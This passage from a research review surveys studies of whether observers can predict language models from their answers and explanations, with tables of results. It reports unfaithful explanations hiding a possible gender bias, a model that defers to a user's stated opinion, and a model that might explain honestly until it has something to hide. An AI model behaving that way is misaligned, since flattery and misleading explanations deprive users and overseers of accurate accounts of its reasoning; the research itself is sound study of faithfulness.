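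| Observer | Right or wrong? | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the most common outcome for the task or question | 58% | 31% |
| People without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| People with feedback on 50 pictures | 76% | 51% |

People learned patterns in the program's answers. The program often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and when asked the time, it tended to say "daytime" instead of giving a clock time. After seeing fifty answers, people predicted the program's answers 20 points better than they would have by always guessing the most common one. However, the test always used the same question as the practice, so it does not show whether people could predict the program's answers to other questions.

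Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave some people explanations of the program's behaviour, either charts of its confidence in its top five answers or maps of the parts of the picture that had influenced it. None of these made a significant difference to how well people predicted its behaviour, whether or not they also had feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

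*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about a similar program. When the program was wrong, people who had seen explanations were better at predicting that it would be. But explanations that only made people more suspicious of the program would have the same effect, and would make their predictions worse when it was right.

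Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped 32 students predict a model's answers. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. LIME, which lists the features that pushed the model towards or away from its answer, raised students' accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points. Explanations that showed a similar known example raised accuracy by 10 points when students had to predict how a changed input would affect the answer. The other methods had no clear effect. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, so we would expect about one significant result even if none of the methods worked. The experiment was also too small to rule out moderate benefits from the methods that seemed to fail.

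A model judged a film review to be positive, and an explanation attributed the verdict to the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the model's verdict on an altered review that said "teary" instead. The explanation could not help them because it applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet".

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. Combining four kinds of explanation earned some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy. Asking people whether they understand a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict what it does.

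These experiments used small, specialised models, and most of the explanations were scores, maps or examples. Explanations written by a modern language model might work better or worse.

### What observers add to the evidence

When observers know little about a target, they have to make assumptions about it, because they cannot use behaviour alone to separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it. Tutors assume that pupils share their own correct understanding, and people watching a moving dot assume that it takes a sensible route. Such assumptions often lead to the right prediction. In the circulatory system experiment, for example, most of the pupils did have the correct model.

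To see how much an observer has learned about the target, researchers could ask the observer to solve each problem before predicting the target's answer. The observer's own answers are a better baseline than the correct ones, because an observer who makes the same mistake as the target can predict it without knowing anything about the target.

The same check works for choices that have no correct answer. Someone who would take a guaranteed €30 but correctly predicts that a friend will gamble is using more than their own preferences.

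## Predicting a language model from its answers alone

Researchers can restart a language model before every question. This lets them ask it about one case in many ways and test whether an observer who has seen some of the answers can predict the others.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether an observer can predict a model's answers by treating the model as if it held a belief. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

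- Medical: does this patient have chronic kidney disease?
- Social: is this player in a game of Werewolf secretly a werewolf?
- Scientific: did one group in a survey experiment score higher than the other on average?

For each case, they gave nine language models 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decision prompts also indicated how likely the event should be before the model says yes. They did so in three ways:

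| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Bet | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Costs | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

These instructions are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Smolin and Wilder also used versions equivalent to thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%. The models wrote some reasoning before each answer, but the observer used only the answers.

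The observer was a statistical model. It assumed that for each case the target has one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as its degree of belief that the event is true. It also assumed that the answers have nothing in common apart from their dependence on z. This formula links z to each decision:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The observer estimates α and β for each prompt, and β must be positive. Together they determine a threshold, which is the value of z at which the target is equally likely to say yes or no. The same formula can be written in terms of odds:

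odds of yes = (odds of z / odds of the threshold)^β

Suppose the threshold for a bet is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and β is 3. A belief of one in three has odds of 1 to 2, twice those of the threshold, so the odds of accepting are 2³, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. A belief of one in nine has odds of 1 to 8, half those of the threshold, so the probability of accepting is 11%. If β were 1, these probabilities would be 67% and 33%, and the decision would be much harder to predict from the belief.

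The test is meaningful only if the formula is restrictive, because a single number can encode any set of answers. For example, 0.1011 could stand for yes to the first, third and fourth prompts and no to the second. If the observer could use any rule to turn z into answers, it could fit a target that accepts a bet when z is 10% or 40% but refuses it when z is 25%, even though such a z would not be a degree of belief. The formula rules this out by requiring β to be positive, so that a higher z makes yes more likely on every decision prompt.

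Smolin and Wilder also tried looser versions, in which each case had two hidden numbers or the relationship between z and the answers could be curved. These predicted almost exactly as well as the simple formula.

### Predicting answers to unseen prompts

The observer learned its formulas from some of the cases and made predictions about others. For each new case, it estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and used that estimate to predict the 13 decisions. It then estimated z from the 13 decisions and predicted the three answers.

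Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions with the concordance index. They took pairs of cases in which the target had answered the same prompt differently and counted how often the observer ranked the two correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the observer scored about 0.8 to 0.95. Its predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers (R-squared), whereas always predicting the average answer to a prompt would account for none. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

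The observer could also predict decisions in a framing it had not been trained on. For this test, it used the same α and β for every prompt and inserted the threshold that the instructions implied, τ:

logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

An observer trained on thresholds and bets can use this formula to predict decisions about costs. Smolin and Wilder also trained the observer on two domains and tested it on the third, then changed domain and framing together. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R-squared was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The observer still needed some of the target's answers about the new case to estimate z, but it could reuse what it had learned about how z affects decisions.

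This worked less well for weaker models, whose thresholds depended on the framing. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed differently. Such a model may give an event a 60% chance but refuse a bet that pays two to one. Smolin and Wilder point out that its answers could still depend on a single belief, with a different threshold for each framing. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested, mostly followed the thresholds in its instructions.

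For the best models, the observer kept over 90% of its advantage over guessing when it used only the probability that the model stated directly and ignored the other answers.

These scores do not show how much the observer learned about a particular model, because any competent model will probably give a 70-year-old with diabetes a higher risk of kidney disease than a healthy 25-year-old. To measure what is specific to the target model, researchers could estimate z from one model's answers and use it to predict another's, much as Hong and Roth swapped reasoning text between models.

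### What the number leaves out

An observer can know a model's degree of belief without knowing how the model arrived at it. Suppose two models both give an older patient with high blood pressure a 30% chance of kidney disease, one because of the patient's age and the other because of the blood pressure. The observer would assign both models the same z and could predict their decisions about this patient equally well. But the observer could not predict what either model would say if the patient were 40, because its formula doesn't use the patient's details. It would have to ask the models about the younger patient and estimate z again.

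Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have found the process. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They also warn that models may form and revise such states differently from people.

They also found that a model's belief about a case can depend on the reasoning it happens to write. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the passages. In the main experiment, the models reasoned afresh for every prompt, so this variation probably limited how well any single z could predict their answers.

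### Asking a model about its answer

An observer who doesn't know the right answer to a question may still be able to predict whether a model got it right. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) let a model answer a question and then asked it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" They recorded the probability that the model would reply "yes" to each. They then used these probabilities and some simpler measures of confidence to train a classifier to predict whether the original answer was correct.

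They compared this method with a classifier that read the model's internal state and with a single question about the model's confidence in its answer. The table gives results for Llama 3 70B. Each score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Task | Follow-up questions | Internal state | One confidence question |
|---|---|---|---|
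| General knowledge (Natural Questions) | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Recognising hate speech (DHate) | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Replies to the follow-up questions could be better evidence than the internal classifier, perhaps because the classifier used the model's internal state at only one point, the end of the text, while the follow-up questions required running the model about 50 more times. The model computes its replies from its internal states, so the replies can't contain anything that was not inside the model. A better method of reading those states might therefore predict more accurately than the follow-up questions on every task.

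The advantage also largely disappeared with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, whose internal states the researchers could not read. On the general knowledge questions, the follow-up method did about as well for these models as asking each question ten times and checking whether the answers agreed.

The replies seem to work as signals regardless of their meaning. When Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated text, the probability of "yes" still helped predict whether the answer was correct, though usually less well. A model's "yes" to whether it can explain its answer may therefore help an observer predict whether the answer is correct, even if the model cannot explain it. Sam and colleagues say they treat the replies as inputs to a predictor, not as explanations of the model's behaviour.

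Their classifier might also have learned which questions are difficult for any model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) addresses this problem for classifiers that read internal states by comparing those that use the target's own states with those that use another model's. Researchers could make a similar comparison with follow-up questions by showing a second model the target's answer and asking it the same questions.

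### Choosing what to ask

Some questions reveal more than others. For the pupil who subtracted wrongly, 63 − 29 separated the two possible rules and 74 − 29 did not. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested whether language models benefit from choosing their own questions. GPT-4o was now the observer, and the targets were rules that the researchers had chosen and could compare with its conclusions. There were three kinds of target:

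- 100 short programs that transform lists of numbers.
- 46 rules for producing strings of letters, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
- Equations that determine which of two baskets of goods someone would prefer.

When GPT-4o saw only random examples, it stopped improving after about ten. Bayesian programs, which weighed possible rules by how plausible they were beforehand and how well they fitted the examples, kept improving as the number of examples rose to 100. However, they had an advantage because the rules they considered were meant to include the true one.

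GPT-4o did better when it could make its own queries after seeing ten random examples. One target accepted only strings with equal numbers of As and Bs, followed by twice as many Cs. GPT-4o's first rule did not require equal numbers of As and Bs. It then tested strings with unequal numbers, found that the target rejected them, and corrected the rule. Its scores also rose by 17% for the programs and 44% for the strings when it could analyse the results after every five queries.

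The same queries were less useful to another observer. When a new run of GPT-4o received the queries and results as ready-made examples, it did worse than the run that had chosen them. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well with GPT-4o's queries as with random examples, or slightly better, but worse than with queries it chose itself. A query may be most useful to the observer whose hypothesis it tests. However, the new GPT-4o run also lacked the analysis the original run had written between queries, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the queries.

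Geng and colleagues examined 20 poor results of each kind from the experiments with random examples. GPT-4o's descriptions were too complicated in 17 of the results for programs, and 16 of those for equations failed to use information in the examples. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better. But the targets were easier than a person or a language model would be, because they always gave the same answer to the same question.

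For the programs and strings, a language model scored GPT-4o's descriptions against the true rules. Its instructions for the programs were to check whether the description handled the variables the same way as the true program. GPT-4o could therefore lose marks for describing a program that no query could have distinguished from the true one.

### Is a model its own best observer?

A language model might be able to predict its own answers in a way that no outsider can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the response it would give if told to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have answered "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The models could not write any reasoning first.

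The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They then tested both on new tasks, and repeated the experiment with the roles reversed:

| Target | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the difference cannot be due to one of them being more capable overall. More training did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

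In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no examples of predictions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time.

The researchers suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. The models also didn't always predict their own short answers better than another model did. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether the question "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama.

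If this explanation is right, a model can predict its answers without knowing anything about how it reasons. A pupil can likewise predict what they will write for 63 − 29 by doing the sum in their head, even if they can't say which rule they follow. *Looking Inward* did not test whether models know their own rules, but Laine and colleagues did in an earlier study. They asked models which of two equally applicable rules they would use to make a decision, and all the models did only slightly better than chance, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

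### Access or resemblance?

Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o predicts it simply because the two models are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing 21 open models, some nearly identical. They measured which of two sentences a model was more likely to produce, and separately asked it which was better English. If models have special access to themselves, a model's stated judgements should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

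Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the more closely one model's judgements matched the other's probabilities, and a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Versions of one model that differed only in their random starting values predicted each other about as well as they predicted themselves. A very similar model may therefore be as useful for predicting a model as the model itself.

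This does not refute Binder and colleagues' result, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves and used different tasks. A direct test would be to train a near-twin of Llama on Llama's answers and see whether it reached 48.5%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* considers both sides and concludes that models have an advantage in modelling themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that recent models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training, but that their success does not readily carry over from one task or model to another.

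In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that a model that simulates its own answers has access that outsiders lack. They argue that this is not introspection in a strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own internal states as such.

They also found that some apparent self-knowledge requires no special access. In an earlier experiment, Ji-An and colleagues divided sentences into two groups by the activity they produced inside a model. After seeing examples, the model could often tell which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could do this at least as well from the words alone. Like the observers who never saw Nisbett and Bellows's job application, the classifier matched the target's self-reports without access to the target.

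Singh and colleagues describe a stricter standard, which they credit to Song and others. To count as introspecting, a model must report on itself more reliably than an outsider could by any method that takes no more computation. Binder and colleagues' models would probably fail this test, because an outsider who can run Llama could ask it to continue "Near the summits of Mount" and look at the second letter of its output.

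## Predicting a language model from its explanations and reasoning text

When a language model explains an answer, readers form expectations about how it will answer other questions. Researchers have tested how often these expectations are right and whether training can make explanations more predictive.

### Convincing explanations that mislead

GPT-4 wrote that it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

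Chen and colleagues reported this example in 2023. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and on judging which of two replies to an online post people had preferred. Language models wrote new questions related to each explanation. Human annotators then inferred from the explanation how the target would answer the new yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4 did the same for the questions about replies. The table gives precision, the share of these inferences that were correct:

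| Target and type of explanation | Yes-or-no questions | Preferred replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reasoning text | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, after-the-fact explanation | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, reasoning text | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4, after-the-fact explanation | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Readers who relied on the explanations would mispredict about one in five of the model's yes-or-no answers. The researchers expected reasoning text to be more precise because the model writes it before answering, but they found no clear difference.

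They also asked people to rate how factually correct and logical each explanation was. These ratings barely correlated with precision (about 0.02), although different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at about 0.38. The researchers tested each explanation on only about six usable questions, so chance could have hidden a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one. They concluded that training models to give explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict.

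### Seven thousand pairs of cases

Precision has no baseline, so Mayne and colleagues measured the gain from explanations instead. They tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employee departures, income, responses to bank marketing, and traffic dilemmas.

They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each collection. For example, a pair might describe two patients with the same symptoms but different ages and cholesterol levels. The target classified the first patient as having heart disease or not and generated an explanation. Five language models then predicted the target's answer for the second patient, both with and without the explanation. The table gives their average accuracy for some of the targets, along with the normalized gain (the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement).

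| Target | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped observers predict the models' answers, and the best removed about a third of the observers' errors. Within the Qwen family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but there was no such trend among the commercial models. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

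Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when the target reported high confidence, but by only 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. This is surprising because the targets' confidence did not predict whether their answers were right.

The benefit also varied by subject, with an average normalized gain of 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30%, meaning they made observers worse at predicting its answers.

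Some errors were unavoidable because the target models were not always consistent. Inconsistency limited the highest possible score for Qwen 3 32B to 77.8%, which explains about a third of the gap between its score of 35.6% and 100%. For Gemma 3 27B, inconsistency explains about a seventh of the gap. Mayne and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to unfaithful explanations, but observers can also draw the wrong conclusion from faithful ones.

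### Explanations that mislead every observer

In one of the traffic dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, killing the men again. Anyone relying on its stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would continue straight ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same as GPT-5.2.

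Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in about 6% to 9% for the larger and commercial models they list. However, the definition does not require that any observer would have been right without the explanation. In some of these cases, the target's answer may have been hard to predict anyway, so the figures probably overstate how often explanations misled observers.

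The GPT-5.2 example suggests that a model might cite a respectable principle to hide a social bias. To see whether this was common, the researchers checked which changes to a case made highly misleading explanations more likely. In the income predictions, changes in education made a difference, but changes in race, sex or age did not. For breast cancer, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy.

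The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant details, and are not usually hiding bias. This is plausible, but the models may also have made little use of race and sex when predicting incomes. If so, there was little bias to hide, and the result does not show what the models would say about a bias that did affect their answers.

### Could another model have explained it as well?

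An explanation might help an observer without containing anything that only the target could know. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They did this for the three best models in each family:

| Target family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from outsider's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
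| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The target's own explanation was better than other models' explanations in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be luck. But observers still got between 88% and 95% of the gain from other models' explanations.

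In one case where it mattered which model wrote the explanation, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The new question was about a second employee, who was better educated and had been at the company longer. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's answer to it correctly after reading GPT-5.2's own explanation and incorrectly after reading Claude's.

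Outsiders' explanations may work so well partly because they correct observers' general tendency to expect too much change. When the target had given the same answer to both cases, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a different answer between 17% and 39% of the time. The targets' own explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An explanation that lists four reasons for an answer suggests that changing one of them may not change the answer, no matter who wrote the explanation.

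Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as privileged self-knowledge. But all the outside models came from other families, so the advantage might instead come from the similarity between the explainer and the target, as Song and colleagues' results with near-identical models suggest. A fairer test of self-knowledge would include explanations from a model nearly identical to the target.

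### Questions about facts and passages

The choice of new questions can affect how useful an explanation seems. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared seven ways of writing such questions, using the same yes-or-no questions as Chen and colleagues. Three of the methods each used a different language model to write variations. The other four made specific changes, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" or adding a relevant fact.

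Explanations raised the prediction accuracy of a weaker observer model by about 31 percentage points on average, and that of a stronger one by about 15. These gains are hard to compare with those in other studies because the observers could apparently leave questions unanswered. The weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that unanswered questions counted as errors. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the observers guessing more often when they had explanations.

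People had to guess every time, and explanations helped them much less. The 28 participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The participants' comments show how explanations helped and misled them. One person used an explanation's mention of free school lunches to predict how the model would answer whether few American students are guaranteed lunch. Another read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. In such cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

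In a later study, Hong and Roth compared models' own explanations with descriptions of which parts of a text had influenced them. The targets were three small open models that answered questions about a passage. The researchers altered parts of the passage, measured how the answer changed, and put the result into words, for example by saying that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. They then asked GPT-5 mini to predict the target's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table gives the gain in percentage points:

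| What the observer read | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's reasoning text | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Target's after-the-fact explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent description of the influential parts | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting the most influential sentence helped the observer at least three times as much as the target's own after-the-fact explanation did. The observer already had the whole passage, so the quotation only showed which part mattered most. Most of the benefit disappeared when a language model turned the same kind of evidence into a fluent sentence. Like Chen and colleagues' result, this suggests that a well-written explanation may still be a poor guide to a model's answers.

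Reasoning text helped the observer most, but much of the useful information in it was about the passage. In one case, the target's reasoning text included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Before seeing this text, the observer predicted that the target would give 1890 as the founding date of the Eastern office. Afterward, it correctly predicted that the target would give no answer. Any careful reader could have noticed that the passage didn't mention the Eastern office, which helps explain why one model's reasoning text was also useful for predicting other models.

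### Summaries and medical advice

An explanation might help a reader predict what a model's news summary will contain, though nobody could predict every word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, broke GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into claims and checked whether its later outputs agreed with them. For example, if an explanation listed the key event and a quotation as things a summary should include, people checked whether the model's summary of another article included both.

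For news summaries, the model did 81% to 89% of what its explanations implied, but for medical suggestions it did only 51% to 59%. The model followed every part of the original explanation when the researchers included it in the instructions, so faulty scoring does not fully explain the low medical score.

Almost any summary of a news article will include the key event, so the high score for summaries is less impressive than it looks. The measure doesn't show how much the explanation helps readers predict the summary. The medical explanations led to predictions that could more easily be wrong, such as which treatment the model would suggest for a particular set of symptoms. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that explanations may work better for tasks that require a skill than for those that require knowing many separate facts.

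### Rewarding reasoning text that helps an observer

If an observer can test whether reasoning text is predictive, developers can use the same test to train a model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, first did this with cues added to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Their method works like this:

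1. The target answers the question with and without the cue.
2. An observer reads the question with the cue, the target's reasoning text and its answer, and predicts the answer it gave without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the target rewrites its reasoning text to be more open about whether the cue influenced it. It tries up to ten times, until the observer predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the target more likely to write the successful text and less likely to write the text that failed.

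The target may still follow the professor. The training rewards it for reporting the cue's influence when the cue changed its answer, and for reporting no influence when the cue made no difference.

The researchers scored the observer with this formula:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognized)

An observer that never suspects a cue scores zero, even when influenced answers are rare. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one of them, the observer detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. An observer without the reasoning text did not improve, so the gain must have come from the text.

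The training also worked for some cues that were not in the training data, but not for cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one.

Hase and Potts then repeated the training with more varied changes, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, but the gains were only about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, the observer improved just as it would have without the reasoning text, because training had made the target's answers easier to predict. They also found no transfer between the two kinds of training, so learning to mention a professor's opinion did not make a model's reasoning text more predictive in general.

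Training of this kind can also change how a model reaches its answer. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it was not. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning her opinion as a reason. After training, it wrote that people would typically consider this unacceptable, then added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". The new text makes her influence clear, but the model now forms its own judgement before deferring to her, which it may not have done before. The text could therefore describe the trained model accurately but not the original one.

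### Learning from thousands of small experiments

Planted cues are easy to study because the researcher knows in advance what might influence the answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another language model then looked for unexpected behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompts.

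For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short computer program's random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigating model renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names were apparently the cause.

The researchers used such experiments to test whether tools that describe a model's internal activity in words could help an observer predict the effect of an edit. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, could read the target's conversation and, in some conditions, use one of three such tools. None improved its predictions. The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. For instance, an observer might learn that Gemma was representing "maximum" and "wrong range" but still have to guess whether they were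 connected.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. After a model answered, they asked it whether a certain change would have altered what it did, and they determined the correct reply by experiment. The trained models did substantially better than untrained ones on new behaviours, on prompts from a different source, and on questions with planted cues. This is broader transfer than Hase and Potts found, perhaps because the training examples were more varied.

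However, these models answered yes-or-no questions about an edit that someone else had suggested. Someone who has already thought of renaming the inputs can try it and see. An explanation would be more useful because it could draw attention to the names before anyone has thought of changing them, but training models to write such explanations gave weaker and mixed results.

The researchers do not claim that the trained models introspect. A model might learn which edits tend to matter for language models in general, such as removing a strict instruction, without learning anything specific to itself. Training a different model on the same experiments, as in Binder and colleagues' test, would help check this.

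### Why the results differ so much

How much explanations help depends partly on the observer. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, they raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 32B, the weakest observer without explanations, from 65.0% to 76.9%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini was more accurate without explanations than Qwen was with them. Explanations also reduced Gemini's errors by a smaller proportion, 23% compared with 34% for Qwen. As observers improve, they can infer more of an explanation's content without seeing it.

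The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on what the baseline contains. Qwen 3 0.6B had the least helpful explanations of the 18 models when observers already knew its answer to the first case. A separate test with the Qwen family also used a baseline in which observers saw only the new case, and against that baseline the same model had the largest gain in its family. It gave nearly the same answer to everything, so seeing one answer was very informative and the explanation added little.

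How much an explanation helps also depends on how much the new question differs from the original. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became less helpful as the number of details that could change rose from one to five. For example, an explanation of why a patient seems healthy may apply to someone a little older, but it's less useful for someone who also has different symptoms and test results.

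The researchers took most of their questions from tables of data, where the relevant details are few and clearly separated. They also tried ordinary written questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. With these, Qwen 3 32B's normalized gain fell from 35.6% to 9.4%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 34.9% to 2.9%. The stereotype questions differed from the others in both subject and format, but the subject may matter more. The traffic dilemmas also involved social judgements, and their gains were low even though the researchers built them from structured data.

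The kind of text matters too, and the studies disagree about which is more useful. Hong and Roth found reasoning text far more useful than after-the-fact explanations, while Mayne and colleagues found the explanations Qwen models addressed to users more useful than the models' reasoning text. Mayne and colleagues' instructions asked for the important details only in the explanation, and the reasoning text was more than five times as long, so observers may have had trouble finding what mattered in it. In Hong and Roth's task, the reasoning text contained facts about the passage that also helped with the next question. Neither result shows that one kind of text is generally closer to how a model reasons.

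### What a gain shows about the process

A positive gain shows that an explanation contains new information that helps the observer predict the target's answers. If the target's own explanation also helps more than an outsider's, some of that information is specific to the target or to models like it. This is evidence against the view that explanations are empty rationalizations.

But an explanation can allow perfect predictions and still describe the wrong process. Suppose a pupil subtracts by equal additions but describes the work as borrowing because the teacher did. Both methods give the same answers, so an observer who believes the explanation will predict every answer correctly. The unfaithful explanation might greatly improve the observer's predictions, especially if the observer had expected the pupil to make mistakes.

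A faithful explanation can also fail to improve predictions. For example, if a model truthfully says that it relied on a patient's age, the explanation will not help an observer who had already guessed that the model would give the same answer for a second patient of the same age. A lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. A wrong prediction is stronger evidence when the explanation clearly implied that prediction and the model answers consistently.

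As with the pupil's two faulty rules, a gain supports one account of the process only if other accounts predict different answers to the new questions. GPT-5.2's choice to continue straight ahead fitted both a principle of not intervening and a preference for saving women. Keeping the same arrangement but making the pedestrians younger would not have distinguished between these explanations. Swapping the men and women did, and the model's stated principle of not intervening failed to predict its new choice.

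Most of these tests also involved models with no obvious reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues say it is unknown whether their results would hold for a model trying to conceal its reasoning. Such a model could explain routine decisions accurately and give a false explanation only when it had something to hide, so its average gain could still be high.

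## Comparing a model's stated reasoning with its internal computation

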